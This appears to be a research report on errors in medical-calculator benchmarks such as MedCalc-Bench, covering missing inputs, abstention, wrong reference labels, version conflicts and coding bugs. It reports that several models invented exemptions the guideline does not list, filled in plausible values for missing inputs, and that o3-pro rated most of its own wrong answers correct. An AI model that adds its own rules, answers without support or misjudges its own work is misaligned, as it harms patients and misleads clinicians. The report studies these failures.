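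An equation needs a number for every input, so a model that must answer has to supply one even when the note doesn't. The benchmark question about the 58-year-old man was to calculate his albumin-corrected anion gap, which helps doctors find the cause of acid in the blood. The uncorrected gap is sodium minus chloride minus bicarbonate, or 136 − 101 − 5 = 30, which is very high. The correction adds 2.5 × (4 − albumin in g/dL), but the note doesn't give his albumin. GPT-4, which extracted the benchmark's inputs, used his haemoglobin of 17.1 g/dL instead. The result was 30 − 32.75 = −2.75, which hid a sign of serious illness.

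### Calculators that do not fit the patient

Ye and colleagues describe another question in which every input was present but the calculation made no sense. A 55-year-old woman with large liver masses became confused, and her glucose was 33 mg/dL, which is dangerously low. The question asked for her sodium corrected for *high* glucose. The formula from the earlier sodium example still returns a number:

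141 + 0.024 × (33 − 100) = 139.4

The result is within the normal range, so it does not reveal a problem. Her glucose was too low to have diluted her sodium, so the right answer is that the calculator does not apply.

A program could block this case by rejecting any glucose below 100. Other exclusions depend on the patient's history, so the model has to find them in the note too. In the SCORE2 study, Ferreira Santos and colleagues found that other models besides Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated eligible patients as exempt, including Gemini 2.5 Pro in 32.5% of eligible cases and Claude Opus 4.1 in 27.5%. Six of the 11 models sometimes justified this with conditions that the guideline does not list. The researchers class a missed exemption as a safety error and a false one as a usability error, but a false exemption can still harm a patient if nobody then works out the score by hand.

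### Old and new versions of the same rule

One MedCalc-Bench calculator converts a patient's opioids into the equivalent daily dose of morphine. For methadone, older guidance from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used a factor that rose with the dose, reaching 12 above 60 mg a day. The current guidance uses 4.7 throughout and warns that the conversion becomes unreliable at higher doses. A patient who takes 80 mg a day therefore has

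80 × 12 = 960 mg of morphine equivalents under the older rule, or 80 × 4.7 = 376 mg under the current one.

Ye and colleagues found that state guidance from Maryland and Utah still reflected the older schedule in 2025, so a model that answers 960 may be using the same rule as a local clinic. Both totals are very high and would probably trigger a warning about high opioid doses. The difference would matter much more to someone using the total to choose a dose of another opioid, because the older figure is about two and a half times the newer one.

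Krohn-Grimberghe lists version conflicts as another of the three main causes of error. One of his examples is CKD-EPI, an estimate of kidney function published in 2009 and revised in 2021. For the 87-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL, the 2009 equation gives 44.9 and the 2021 equation gives 48.6. These results are far enough apart for the benchmark to mark one of them wrong, and they fall on either side of 45, a boundary between stages of kidney disease.

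A new version of a calculator can also change which inputs a note must contain. The 2009 CKD-EPI equation for kidney function multiplies the result by 1.159 for Black patients, while the 2021 version does not use race. The original MELD score for severe liver disease needs bilirubin, creatinine and a clotting test, and MELD 3.0 also needs sodium, albumin and sex. A note without albumin can therefore have enough information to calculate the original score but not MELD 3.0.

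Two people can use the same equation but apply different conventions. Vera Zúñiga wrote code for five of the benchmark's calculators and ran it on the benchmark's inputs. The code reproduced every label for HEART, CURB-65, PERC and Wells in the main sample, but only 51% for Cockcroft-Gault, because the benchmark has its own rules for choosing the weight. Giving the model a written rule helps only if the rule is complete. *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models* (2026) reports 18 calculator descriptions that omitted a constant, unit, branch or convention that the benchmark applies. The Charlson index description left out the age bands, which are worth up to four points. Another gave two conflicting formulas for body surface area without specifying which to use.

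### When to give no score

Abstention (giving no score) is meant for cases where a needed input is missing or the calculator does not fit the patient. Doubt about timing or which version of a rule to use seldom requires abstention, because a model can state the date and rule it used, or give both results. For example, "376 mg (current CDC factor)" is far more useful than a bare number or a refusal.

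Every answer in the original MedCalc-Bench is a number or date, so a model that declines to answer is always marked wrong. Ye and colleagues let models answer "unknown" and gave credit when that was correct, as it was for about 7% of the test answers that their recalculation settled. They told models to answer "unknown" only when key information was clearly missing and the model could not reasonably infer it. They argue that a safe system should pass unusual cases to a person but rarely abstain on ordinary ones, since otherwise automation saves little time.

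A model can abstain too often or too rarely, and the way researchers count errors can hide one of these problems. In the SCORE2 study, two of the 30 vignettes did not give the patient's smoking status, which SCORE2 requires. GPT-5 had a sound reason to withhold a category in these cases, and did so in four of its 60 answers. Eight of the other models gave a category every time. The cardiologists had nevertheless agreed on a category for every patient, and Ferreira Santos and colleagues counted the four abstentions as wrong, which favours models that guess. GPT-5's accuracy was 58% with the abstentions included and 62.5% on the cases it answered, about the same as GPT-4.1's 62%.

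How a question is put also affects whether a model abstains. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, tested models on multiple-choice medical questions and found that even accurate ones often failed to abstain when uncertain. Adding an explicit option to abstain helped consistently, while larger models and more advanced prompts helped little. Models do better when the information they need is entirely absent. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) reports that, under ordinary prompting, almost every model behaved correctly when asked for pain scores from transcripts that contained no information about pain. A model is more likely to give an unsupported score when a note contains half the inputs, because it can compute most of the score.

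### Giving a range instead

A missing input does not always leave the decision open. For a scoring rule, the possible totals run from

lowest total = known points + the fewest points the missing inputs could add

to

highest total = known points + the most points they could add.

If the lowest and highest possible scores fall in the same risk group, the missing inputs cannot change the decision. CURB-65 has three risk groups: 0–1, 2, and 3 or more. For example, urea, worth one point, may be missing while the other four criteria are known.

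| Points from the other criteria | Possible totals | Does urea matter to the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1 | No |
| 1 | 1 to 2 | Yes |
| 2 | 2 to 3 | Yes |
| 3 | 3 to 4 | No |
| 4 | 4 to 5 | No |

For the patient with one known point, "1 to 2, urea missing" shows that the urea result would decide between sending the patient home and considering hospital. A clinician who saw only "1" would send the patient home, although urea may never have been measured. Giving no score would be safer, but it would discard the four criteria already checked.

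Equations can also return a range if someone sets plausible limits for the missing value. If the 58-year-old man's albumin is between 2 and 5 g/dL, his corrected anion gap is between 27.5 and 35, which is high across the whole range. But if the 87-year-old man's weight were known only to be between 35 and 180 kg, his creatinine clearance could be anywhere from 18 to 95 mL/min, a range too wide to use for dosing.

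A range treats unlikely combinations the same as likely ones, so it can be wider than a clinician's real uncertainty. It can also be wrong if the model extracts an input incorrectly. When Vera Zúñiga applied the method to 584 published case reports, the benchmark's category fell outside the possible range in 5–7% of them, mainly because of extraction errors.

### Removing an input to see what models do

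Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026), in *ClinDet-Bench*, tested whether models can tell when missing information matters. A physician wrote 94 short cases for 16 scoring systems. Some were complete. In others, the physician left out inputs so that the decision was either still certain or truly open. If S_min and S_max are the lowest and highest possible totals and T is the action threshold, the decision is certain when

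S_min ≥ T or S_max < T

and open in every other case. Each model had to answer "Met", "Not met" or "Unable to determine", and the researchers tested it only on scores that it had explained correctly beforehand. On complete cases, all eight models were at least 93% correct. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the incomplete ones. The cautious prompt told the model to think step by step and to choose "Unable to determine" if unsure, adding that the user would be imprisoned and fined for any mistakes.

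| Model | Decision certain, plain prompt | Decision certain, cautious prompt | Decision open, plain prompt | Decision open, cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85 | 85 | 11 | 57 |
| o3-pro | 97 | 97 | 34 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | 82 | 86 | 57 | 70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 100 | 43 | 67 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93 | 93 | 57 | 77 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81 | 62 | 64 | 86 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 89 | 89 | 32 | 43 |
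| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 72 | 62 | 69 |

With the plain prompt, GPT-5.2 chose "Unable to determine", one of its three options, in only 11% of the open cases. The researchers classified 125 wrong answers that models gave when reasoning step by step. In 102 of them, the model had filled in a plausible value for a missing input.

Gemini 3 Pro did this openly. A 46-year-old man with pancreatitis met none of the four Glasgow-Imrie criteria that his case description covered, and results for the other four were missing. His total could therefore be anything from 0 to 4, and 3 or more counts as severe. Gemini listed the missing tests and worked out that three of the four would have to be abnormal to reach that threshold. It then answered "Not met" because the available results were reassuring. This may well be the right guess about the patient, but the question was whether the score had established it,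 and the missing tests are meant to identify severe cases in patients whose other results look reassuring.

GPT-5.2 made the opposite mistake with a newborn's Apgar score. The known items came to 7 and muscle tone was missing, so the total was between 7 and 9. A score of 7 or more is normal, but GPT-5.2 answered that it could not tell.

Under the cautious prompt, all eight models tested by Watanabe and colleagues improved on the open cases, and only Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1 got worse on the cases where the answer was certain. These results do not support the paper's conclusion that reducing premature answers "inevitably increases unnecessary abstention", although across models and prompts, those that did better on open cases tended to do worse on the certain ones (a correlation of −0.45). With 21 to 32 cases per figure, small changes mean little, but GPT-5.2's rise from 11% to 57%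 is too large to dismiss. Asking models to check their own answers did not help. o3-pro judged all 32 of its plain-prompt answers on the open cases to be correct, but only 11 were.

These models date from 2025 or earlier. Vera Zúñiga tested a newer one, Claude Opus 5.5, and let it ask a simulated clinician for missing facts. The alternative was a system that combined a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with code. The model marked each input as present, absent or unknown. The code then worked out the range and asked only about inputs that could change the risk category. The "unreliable" clinician in the table could not answer 10% of the questions and answered another 5% wrongly.

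| Approach | Questions per patient | Right category, ideal clinician | Category too low, ideal clinician | Right category, unreliable clinician | Category too low, unreliable clinician |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about every unknown input | 1.78 | 99.4% | 0.1% | 87.0% | 0.3% |
| Ask only if the answer could change the category | 0.92 | 99.4% | 0.1% | 87.0% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 decides what to ask | 0.99 | 99.6% | 0.1% | 83.5% | 0.5% |
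| Treat missing as normal | 0.21 | 91.2% | 8.5% | 88.0% | 8.4% |

Claude Opus 5.5 answered before the category was certain in 0.2% of cases with the ideal clinician and 2.7% with the unreliable one. These rates are far lower than the older models', but Claude also had a list of the required inputs, a calculator to run and someone to ask, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the newer model. The code never answered early and asked no irrelevant questions, whereas 9.5% of Claude's questions were irrelevant.

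With the unreliable clinician, the system that treated missing findings as normal had the highest accuracy in the table, because abstentions counted as errors and it seldom abstained. When it answered, it was right about 90% of the time, compared with roughly 97% for the two approaches in which code chose the questions. The notes and the clinician were artificial, and a model from the same family as the extractor wrote the notes, so the differences between approaches are more reliable than the near-perfect scores.

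The published case reports were much less complete. Only 52% contained enough information to determine the risk category.

| Calculator | Reports that determine the category | Right category if missing means normal |
|---|---|---|
| PERC | 90% | 94% |
| Cockcroft-Gault | 88% | 71% |
| CURB-65 | 49% | 82% |
| Wells (lung clot) | 19% | 81% |
| HEART | 13% | 22% |

PERC does well because a single worrying criterion decides the result. HEART needs a judgement of the history, an electrocardiogram, a troponin and a list of risk factors, and few case reports supply them all. Its 13% comes from 125 reports in the benchmark's training set. The figure was 60% among the 20 HEART notes in the test set, so it depends heavily on who wrote the notes and why. The last column also relies on the benchmark's labels, some of which are wrong. In a hospital, a troponin that is missing from the note may be in the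 laboratory system, and a clinician can often supply the other missing inputs, but only if the software reports what is missing. Zhong and colleagues' system cannot yet ask for clarification, which they leave to future work.

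## What counts as the correct score: errors in the reference answers

Every accuracy figure from MedCalc-Bench depends on its reference labels. When a label is wrong, the benchmark marks a correct answer as an error and gives credit to a model that repeats the mistake. Audits of the original release found many wrong labels, some because GPT-4 had misread a note and others because the code that computed the answers was faulty.

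### How a language model helped write the answers

For most labels, GPT-4 extracted the inputs, a person checked them and a script computed the answer. In a preprint, Khandekar and colleagues credited the check to "medical professionals". In the published version, they wrote that one person with a medical background verified the values, because the team had few such annotators. They also acknowledged that people can disagree about descriptive inputs, such as whether a patient has the kidney disease that counts toward HAS-BLED, a bleeding-risk score.

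This process is circular, because GPT-4 helped produce the answers that the researchers then used to test language models, including GPT-4 itself. If GPT-4 misreads a note and the checker misses the error, GPT-4 may well misread the note in the same way when tested and be marked correct. A model that reads the note correctly will be marked wrong. The check missed even the haemoglobin value that GPT-4 had recorded as albumin, although no patient could have an albumin that high.

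### Auditing the labels with a newer model

In 2025, Ye and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to check all 1,047 original test labels. In the first phase, they gave the model the note, the question, the label, the values GPT-4 had extracted and a description of the calculator's logic. They let it look up scoring rules on the web and told it to flag only clinically meaningful errors. They ran this audit five times and counted a label as a likely error if at least four runs flagged it. The audit found 279 likely errors (26.6% of labels) across 40 of the 55 calculators. A physician on the team reviewed seven of these labels and agreed with the flag each time.

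The second phase hid the existing labels from Gemini, because an auditor who sees an answer may be swayed by it. Gemini received only the note and the question, could use web search and Python, and had to compute the score or answer "unknown". A new label generally required four of five runs to agree, though three were enough if a fourth run's answer was very close.

| Result of the recomputation | Cases | Share of test set |
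|---|---|---|
| New label within 5% of the original | 601 | 57.4% |
| New label differs by more than 5% | 220 | 21.0% |
| New label is "unknown" | 66 | 6.3% |
| Runs disagreed, so no new label | 160 | 15.3% |

The 220 answers that differ from the original labels and the 66 unanswerable questions make up 27.3% of the test set. Ye and colleagues call this a minimum, because the 160 unresolved cases are hard and their original labels are probably unreliable too.

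The two phases produced almost the same error rate, but this only weakly confirms the rate, because the phases may have flagged different cases and both relied on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers acknowledge that if Gemini consistently misapplies a scoring rule, five runs will give the same wrong answer.

### Fifty contested cases

Three physicians on the team then recomputed 50 of the scores, with one physician per case. In most cases they saw neither label. Their scores matched the new labels in 37 cases (74%, 95% confidence interval 60–84%) and the original labels in 10 (20%, 95% confidence interval 11–33%). This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

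However, these 50 cases do not represent the whole test set. The team ranked cases by how much the old and new labels differed, treated every "unknown" as the largest possible difference, and sampled from that ranking. A random sample of 50 would have included about 29 cases on which the labels agreed. The original labels were therefore right far more often than 20% of the time across the benchmark.

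The share of wrong labels may also be below 27.3%, because the physicians agreed with the original label in a fifth of the contested cases they reviewed. If that held for all 286, about 229 of those labels would be wrong, or 22% of the test set. If every unresolved label were wrong as well, the total would reach 37%. This range is rough because the 50 cases are not typical even of the contested ones. The comparison with physicians also counted most whole-number scores that were one point off as matches, whereas the benchmark requires an exact match.

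In their own extrapolation to the full test set, Ye and colleagues estimate an average error of at least 19.8% for the original labels and at most 9.3% for the new ones. The calculation assumes that old and new labels agree within 5% in all 761 cases that Gemini did not flag. But 160 of those cases have no new label, so the assumption is known to hold only for the other 601.

### How wrong labels distort a model's score

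If a share e of the labels is wrong, a model's measured accuracy is

measured accuracy = (1 − e) × a + e × b

where a is how often the model matches the correct labels and b is how often it reproduces the wrong ones. A model that always gives the right answer has a = 1 and b = 0, so it scores 1 − e. With 27% of labels wrong, a perfect model would score 73%.

Ye and colleagues tested four leading models from early 2026, with web search and code, on the 887 cases that had a new label. The models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the original labels, and 16 to 23 percentage points higher against the revised labels, which included the physicians' corrections.

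A model that matched Gemini's new labels every time would score only 67.8% (601 of 887) against the original labels. The four models already scored close to that, so the original labels were of little use for comparing them. A model that improved further might have scored lower, because it would no longer repeat GPT-4's mistakes.

The gain of 16 to 23 points probably overstates how much errors in the original labels lowered these models' scores. Most of the revised labels come from a language model, and other models may misread the notes in the same way. The 887 cases also exclude those on which Gemini gave inconsistent answers, which are likely to be harder for other models too. Still, the physicians agreed with the new labels much more often than with the old ones, which suggests that most of the improvement is real.

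### Training on wrong labels

Developers also use benchmark labels to train models. To see what wrong labels do there, Ye and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, on the same 4,593 cases. One copy learned from the original labels and the other from labels that Gemini had recomputed. For each question, the model wrote eight answers, and each earned

reward = 0.1 × (1 if the answer is readable) + 0.9 × (1 if it matches the label)

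Training makes answers with an above-average reward more likely and the rest less likely. With a label like the anion gap of −2.75, an answer that treats haemoglobin as albumin gets the full reward, while the correct answer, "unknown", gets only 0.1. But if none of the eight answers matches a wrong label, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the case. That may be one reason training can still work when some labels are wrong.

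The table gives the percentage of correct answers after training. MedQA is a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions, and the last two tests are later editions of MedCalc-Bench.

| Test | Trained on original labels | Trained on new labels |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cases labelled by physicians | 38.4 | 51.9 |
| 887 cases with recomputed labels | 62.6 | 71.4 |
| MedQA | 78.2 | 79.2 |
| MedCalc-Bench v1.2 | 63.0 | 64.1 |
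| MedCalc-Bench-Verified | 62.3 | 64.2 |

Both copies scored 28% on the physicians' cases before training. After training, the gap between them was 13.5 points, or about seven patients, in a sample chosen because the two sets of labels disagreed. On the 887 cases, the second copy had an advantage because it had learned from the same source that supplied the answers.

Abstention may explain much of the gap. The original labels never include "unknown", so the first copy earned only the reward for readability when it declined to answer. "Unknown" is the recomputed label in 7.4% of the 887 cases, so learning when to abstain could account for up to 7.4 points of the roughly 9-point gap. Knowing when to abstain would help much less on MedQA, where every question has an answer. Across the last three tests in the table, the average advantage was about one point. The experiment is good evidence that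 wrong labels teach a model the wrong answers to similar questions, but it found little harm to the model's other medical abilities.

Errors can also spread without training. *Skill Retrieval Augmentation for Agentic AI* (2026) relies mainly on the benchmark's step-by-step explanations to create a set of reusable instructions for each calculator, which a model can retrieve when needed. Templates in the benchmark's code generate those explanations, so a wrong factor in the code could end up in the instructions.

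### A misspelt key and other coding errors

Correct inputs still give a wrong label if the script applies the wrong rule. In *MedCalc-Bench Doesn’t Measure What You Think*, Krohn-Grimberghe compared the code for all 55 calculators with original publications, MDCalc and clinical guidelines. He lists more than 20 errors, including those below. The effects for the opioid and kidney calculators were calculated for this report from the wrong and corrected factors.

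| Calculator | Error in the code | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Charlson index | "liver_diease" in place of "liver_disease" | Liver disease never earns points |
| APACHE-II (severity of illness in intensive care) | Two names for the same chronic illness field | Chronic illness never earns points |
| Morphine equivalents | Factor of 0.13 for fentanyl patches instead of 2.4 | A patch releasing 25 µg an hour counts as 3.25 mg of morphine a day instead of 60 mg |
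| CKD-EPI 2021 (kidney function) | Constant of 0.7 for men instead of 0.9 | The 87-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL gets 36.0 instead of 48.6 |
| Glasgow-Blatchford (bleeding in the gut) | Urea nitrogen of exactly 70 mg/dL in the wrong band | 4 points instead of 6 |

A single missing letter, as in the Charlson error, can go unnoticed. The program stores each finding under a name, or key, and looks up that key when it adds the points. If it looks for a misspelt key, it finds nothing and treats the disease as absent, without crashing or giving a warning. The result is still correct for everyone without liver disease.

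The fentanyl factor was probably copied from the wrong row, since older CDC conversion tables give 0.13 for fentanyl tablets that dissolve in the mouth. Ye and colleagues found that the script for the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, counted one component twice.

A hospital's own software could contain the same errors. A misread note usually affects one patient, but a coding error affects every patient with the relevant feature, often in the same direction. A Charlson program with the misspelt key would make everyone with liver disease seem less ill than they are. Testing the program on a few ordinary patients would not reveal the problem. The test cases need to include at least one patient for every branch of the rule and a value at each cut-off.

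Recent code has similar faults. A steroid converter in the system built by Zhong and colleagues searched for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone". Because the first name is part of the second, the program apparently treated hydrocortisone as cortisone. Since 25 mg of cortisone is equivalent to 20 mg of hydrocortisone, this error makes the converted dose 20% too low.

Some of Krohn-Grimberghe's corrections are debatable. He replaced MELD-Na, a score for liver disease, with the newer MELD 3.0, which is a choice between versions rather than the correction of an error. His new urea cut-off for CURB-65 is further from the original rule than the cut-off it replaced. He worked alone with extensive help from language models, and he does not report how many labels each error changed. His list is therefore better evidence that the code needed checking than of how many labels were wrong.

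Code can also implement a published formula correctly when the formula itself is outdated. A single reviewer for *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models* found concerns in the medical literature about 16 of the 55 calculators, including four that a guideline had replaced. Since the calculators' own output serves as the reference answer, a model that uses an outdated formula is still marked correct.

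### "Verified" releases and scores that cannot be compared

The creators of MedCalc-Bench have revised it several times since November 2025, and other researchers have made their own corrected sets.

| Version | Test cases | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Original (v1.0), 2024 | 1,047 | – |
| Subset by Wang and colleagues, 2025 | 940 | A clinician reviewed doubtful cases, and the team removed 108 faulty or outdated ones |
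| Recomputed labels by Ye and colleagues | 887 | New labels from Gemini, with 50 cases checked by physicians |
| v1.2, November 2025 | 1,100 | About 70% of the original test cases and annotations replaced |
| MedCalc-Bench-Verified, from December 2025 | 1,100 | Presented as a replacement for v1.2 |

Ye and colleagues welcome the official revisions but criticise their documentation. The release notes mention repaired calculators and replaced notes but don't explain how the creators chose or checked the new labels, or what "verified" means. Errors also remained in the Verified set. Krohn-Grimberghe blamed 19 wrong answers there on the benchmark. Ten of them came from the mismatched field names in APACHE-II, which affected half of that calculator's 20 cases.

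Ye and colleagues tested how much the version matters by running the same two Claude models on v1.0 and v1.2 with the same prompt and Python. They compared the results with the figures Anthropic published in January 2026, when it launched Claude for Healthcare.

| Model | Anthropic's figure | v1.0 | v1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.9% | 50.7% | 65.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.4% | 62.6% | 80.5% |

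Changing only the version raised Sonnet 4.5's score by almost 18 points. Better labels probably explain part of this, but v1.2 also contains mostly different cases, which may be easier. Anthropic did not specify which version it used, but its figures are closer to the v1.0 results. Sonnet's published score is still 8 points below the v1.0 result, so prompts and marking can matter even when the dataset is the same.

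Papers do not always make clear which version of the test set they used. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests, describes a set of 1,100 questions but cites the 2024 paper, whose set had 1,047. A reader who follows the citation could easily compare the *Medmarks* results with GPT-4's original 50.9%, which was measured on the 1,047-question set.

Rankings that combine versions can also mislead. In Krohn-Grimberghe's list of published results, which he marks as not directly comparable, Qwen3-8B is second with 71.4%, above Claude Opus 4.5 with 61.3%. The small model's ten-point lead may come entirely from the labels, because its score comes from Ye and colleagues' training experiment and was measured against their recomputed labels, while Anthropic probably used the original labels for Claude.

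### Cases with more than one defensible answer

Better checking can correct a label when the note supports only one answer, but not when the question doesn't specify which day to score or which version of a rule to use. Comments from the physicians who worked with Ye and colleagues suggest that underspecified questions caused a substantial share of the disagreements over labels.

Even the original description of a rule can be unclear. Vera Zúñiga, an emergency physician, implemented six calculators from their primary sources and found ambiguities in the troponin bands of HEART and in the urea nitrogen equivalent for CURB-65. Zúñiga chose one reading of each and documented it. Another careful programmer could choose differently, and the two programs would give some patients different scores.

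Clinicians also differ in their judgement, as the eight doctors in the SCORE2 study did. Only one physician scored each of the 50 contested cases, so nobody knows how often a second physician would have agreed. Some of the 13 new labels that did not match the physician's answer might have matched another physician's.

Ye and colleagues suggest that, where clinicians often disagree, it may be better to treat the correct answer as a distribution than as a single number. Suppose six out of ten doctors give a patient a HEART score of 5 and four give a 4, because they differ on how suspicious the history is. A benchmark that accepts only 5 would mark a model wrong for giving the same score as four of the ten doctors. Accepting both answers would be fairer, but it would also accept a 4 from a model that scored the history as most doctors did and lost the point by missing a risk factor.

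Marking the inputs separately would expose that mistake and show which disagreements are about the facts in the note and which are about clinical judgement. Krohn-Grimberghe recommends separate marks for the extracted values and the final answer. For inputs such as the HEART history, several clinicians would still have to read the same notes independently to establish how much agreement to expect from a model.

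## Handing the calculation to code: what it fixes and what it leaves

A system that lists its inputs separately can also leave the calculation to ordinary code. The language model reads the note and passes the inputs to a program, which computes the score. Researchers call this tool use. It prevents arithmetic mistakes and, if the program contains the right rule, errors in the formula. It does not correct inputs that the model has misread.

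### Filling in a form

The model receives the note together with a form, or schema, that lists each input with its type and its accepted units or categories. For the 87-year-old man from the first section, a completed form for the Cockcroft-Gault equation might look like this:

| Field | Type | Accepted units or categories | Model's entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Category | Male, female | Male |
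| Age | Number | Years | 87 years |
| Weight | Number | kg, lb | 48 kg |
| Height | Number | cm, in | 163 cm |
| Serum creatinine | Number | mg/dL, µmol/L | 1.4 mg/dL |

The program first checks the form and rejects entries such as a blank age, a weight written as "thin" or a creatinine in an unlisted unit. Developers can similarly check that every field name the program looks up is on the form. That check would have exposed the misspelt "liver_diease" in MedCalc-Bench's code.

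The model only has to make five correct entries. The program then converts units, applies the calculator's conventions and does the arithmetic. Here it uses the man's actual weight, because he is lighter than his ideal weight, and returns 25.24 mL/min.

### Hand-written calculators and calculators built from abstracts

The first tools of this kind were calculators that people had programmed. Goodell and colleagues, at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, noticed that doctors use websites such as MDCalc instead of doing the sums in their heads, and built OpenMedCalc, a free set of calculators that a language model can call directly. Their post *Why Are Large Language Models Bad at Medical Math?* reports that access to these tools raised accuracy on 48 medical calculations from 33% to over 95%.

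The review *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* reports that, in a study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, wrong answers fell from 64% to 4.8% for GPT-based systems and from 88% to 16% for Llama-based ones. Both could call the same calculators, so the remaining gap probably comes from how well the models chose a calculator and filled in its inputs. *MeNTi* (2025) extended the approach to nested calls, in which one tool can use another, and supplied 281 tools and 100 test cases built by physicians.

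A hand-written library contains only the calculators that someone has programmed. *AgentMD* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead used language models to build a library from the medical literature. A search of PubMed, the main index of medical research, returned 339,952 articles, and GPT-3.5 selected 33,033 that seemed to describe a new risk score. GPT-4 drafted 24,190 calculators from the abstracts, each with Python code. It then checked its drafts against six questions, such as whether a draft defined the inputs exactly as the article did, and 2,164 passed.

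Three annotators examined 100 of these calculators, the 50 most cited and 50 chosen at random, and rated the logic correct in 87.6%. At that rate, about 270 calculators in the library would have faulty logic, even though GPT-4 had rejected nine drafts out of ten. The system's results agreed with manual calculations for 91.6% of 500 sets of inputs that GPT-4 had made up. On 100 harder sets written by people, many with values close to a cut-off, agreement fell to 84.0%. Users would struggle to check the rarer calculators, because 96% of the random sample had no online version to compare with.

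AgentMD with GPT-4 scored 87.7% on 350 multiple-choice questions, compared with 40.9% for GPT-4 alone. The comparison favours AgentMD because Jin and colleagues based the questions on calculators in AgentMD's library that had passed the annotators' checks. Khandekar and colleagues criticise the evaluations of both OpenMedCalc and AgentMD for relying on small or automatically constructed datasets.

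AgentMD did less well on real notes. Physicians chose 16 calculators, ran AgentMD on 698 emergency department notes from Yale and reviewed the five highest-risk patients for each calculator. When the calculator at least partly suited the patient, they rated the calculation fully correct in 52.3% of cases and partly correct in 28.5%. HEART and a rule for neck injuries did worst, because AgentMD made wrong assumptions about missing values, even though its instructions call for a range from the best to the worst case when an input is missing. Reviewing only the highest scores may exaggerate the error rate, since a misreading that adds points also moves a patient up the ranking.

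### Writing each calculator once and testing it

Zhong and colleagues also have a model write the calculators, but they look up each rule and test the code before using it. Their system works in three stages:

1. It searches sites such as MDCalc for the calculator's rule, and a model turns what it finds into a specification with the inputs, formula, conditions and output format.
2. GPT-5.5 writes a Python program from the specification. The system runs the program on eight randomly chosen training cases for that calculator, using the annotated inputs, and sends any crashes or wrong answers back to GPT-5.5, which can revise the code up to four times. The system then stores the program for all later patients.
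3. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model that the researchers had trained further on this task, reads each note and fills in the form. Its prompt includes three completed examples for the same calculator.

Writing all 55 programs took 147 calls to GPT-5.5. After that, processing each patient took an average of 2.6 seconds on two graphics cards. The smaller model can run on a hospital's own computers, which matters when patient notes are not allowed to leave the hospital.

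The system got 86.73% of the 1,100 cases in MedCalc-Bench-Verified right. To see which parts mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time:

| Version | Correct scores |
|---|---|
| Full system | 86.73% |
| Qwen3-8B without the further training | 83.73% |
| No form and no examples in the extraction prompt | 79.18% |
| No code, with the trained Qwen3-8B answering directly | 69.46% |

They also compared several sets of programs, first with perfect inputs and then with the inputs that Qwen3-8B had extracted.

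| How the programs were written | Correct with perfect inputs | Correct with extracted inputs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, without looking up rules or repairing code | 74.45% | 73.27% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus, with both | 84.45% | 76.18% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, with both | 89.00% | 82.82% |
| GPT-5.5, with both | 94.91% | 86.73% |

Using code added 17 points, but exact arithmetic seems to account for only a small part of that. Programs that GPT-5.5 wrote from memory scored 73.27%, less than four points above the version without code. Looking up the rules and repairing the programs added the other 13.5 points. The researchers introduced these two steps together, so their separate effects are unknown.

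Part of the gain may also come from matching the benchmark's conventions, since the eight test cases show GPT-5.5 how to round numbers and format dates. If the reference answer to a test case is wrong, the repair step may change correct code to reproduce the error. Zhong and colleagues tested new notes but not new calculators, so accuracy could be lower for calculators that have no labelled cases to check the code against.

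Of the 146 wrong answers, 80 had at least one wrong input and 66 had every required input right. Perfect reading would have left 56 errors (94.9% accuracy), and perfect programs would have left about 80 (roughly 92.7%). Perfecting only the reading or only the code would therefore still have left more than one score in 20 wrong.

These counts also point to a fault in how inputs pass from the model to the code. The programs failed on only 56 cases with the reference inputs, but on 66 with inputs counted as matching the reference. At least ten of those 66 failures must therefore involve inputs that the code handled differently from the reference, possibly because of a different spelling or date format.

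Storing tested programs may not be more accurate than having a strong model write new code for each patient. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 86.24% when it wrote new code each time, half a point from the stored programs' score, and Zhong and colleagues note that this difference is not evidence of an advantage. However, the stored programs are easier to inspect, because a hospital can review 55 programs but not a new one for every patient.

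### A steroid dose that came out a fifth too low

One of the 66 errors involved a patient taking 162.935 mg of hydrocortisone by mouth. The question asked for the equivalent dose of dexamethasone, a much stronger steroid. Qwen3-8B extracted both drugs, the dose and the route correctly. In the standard conversion, 20 mg of hydrocortisone, 25 mg of cortisone and 0.75 mg of dexamethasone are equivalent, so the answer should be

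162.935 × 0.75 ÷ 20 = 6.11 mg

The program had to match the drug's name to a row in the conversion table. It first tested whether the name contained "cortisone" and only then whether it contained "hydrocortisone". Every name that contains the second word also contains the first, so the program could never reach the second test. It treated the drug as cortisone and calculated

162.935 × 0.75 ÷ 25 = 4.89 mg

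This is 20% too low, and the program would make the same error in every conversion from hydrocortisone. Testing for the longer name first, or requiring the whole name to match, would fix the error.

The reference label, 6.029 mg, is slightly wrong too. It equals the dose multiplied by 0.037, but the correct factor is 0.75 ÷ 20, or 0.0375, so the benchmark's code probably dropped the last digit before multiplying. Krohn-Grimberghe's *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* lists this kind of intermediate rounding among the steroid converter's faults. The label is only 1.3% too low, so the benchmark's 5% tolerance would still accept the correct answer, 6.11 mg.

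Eight random test cases can easily miss a fault like this. If a share b of cases uses a particular branch of the code, the chance that none of the eight does is

(1 − b)⁸

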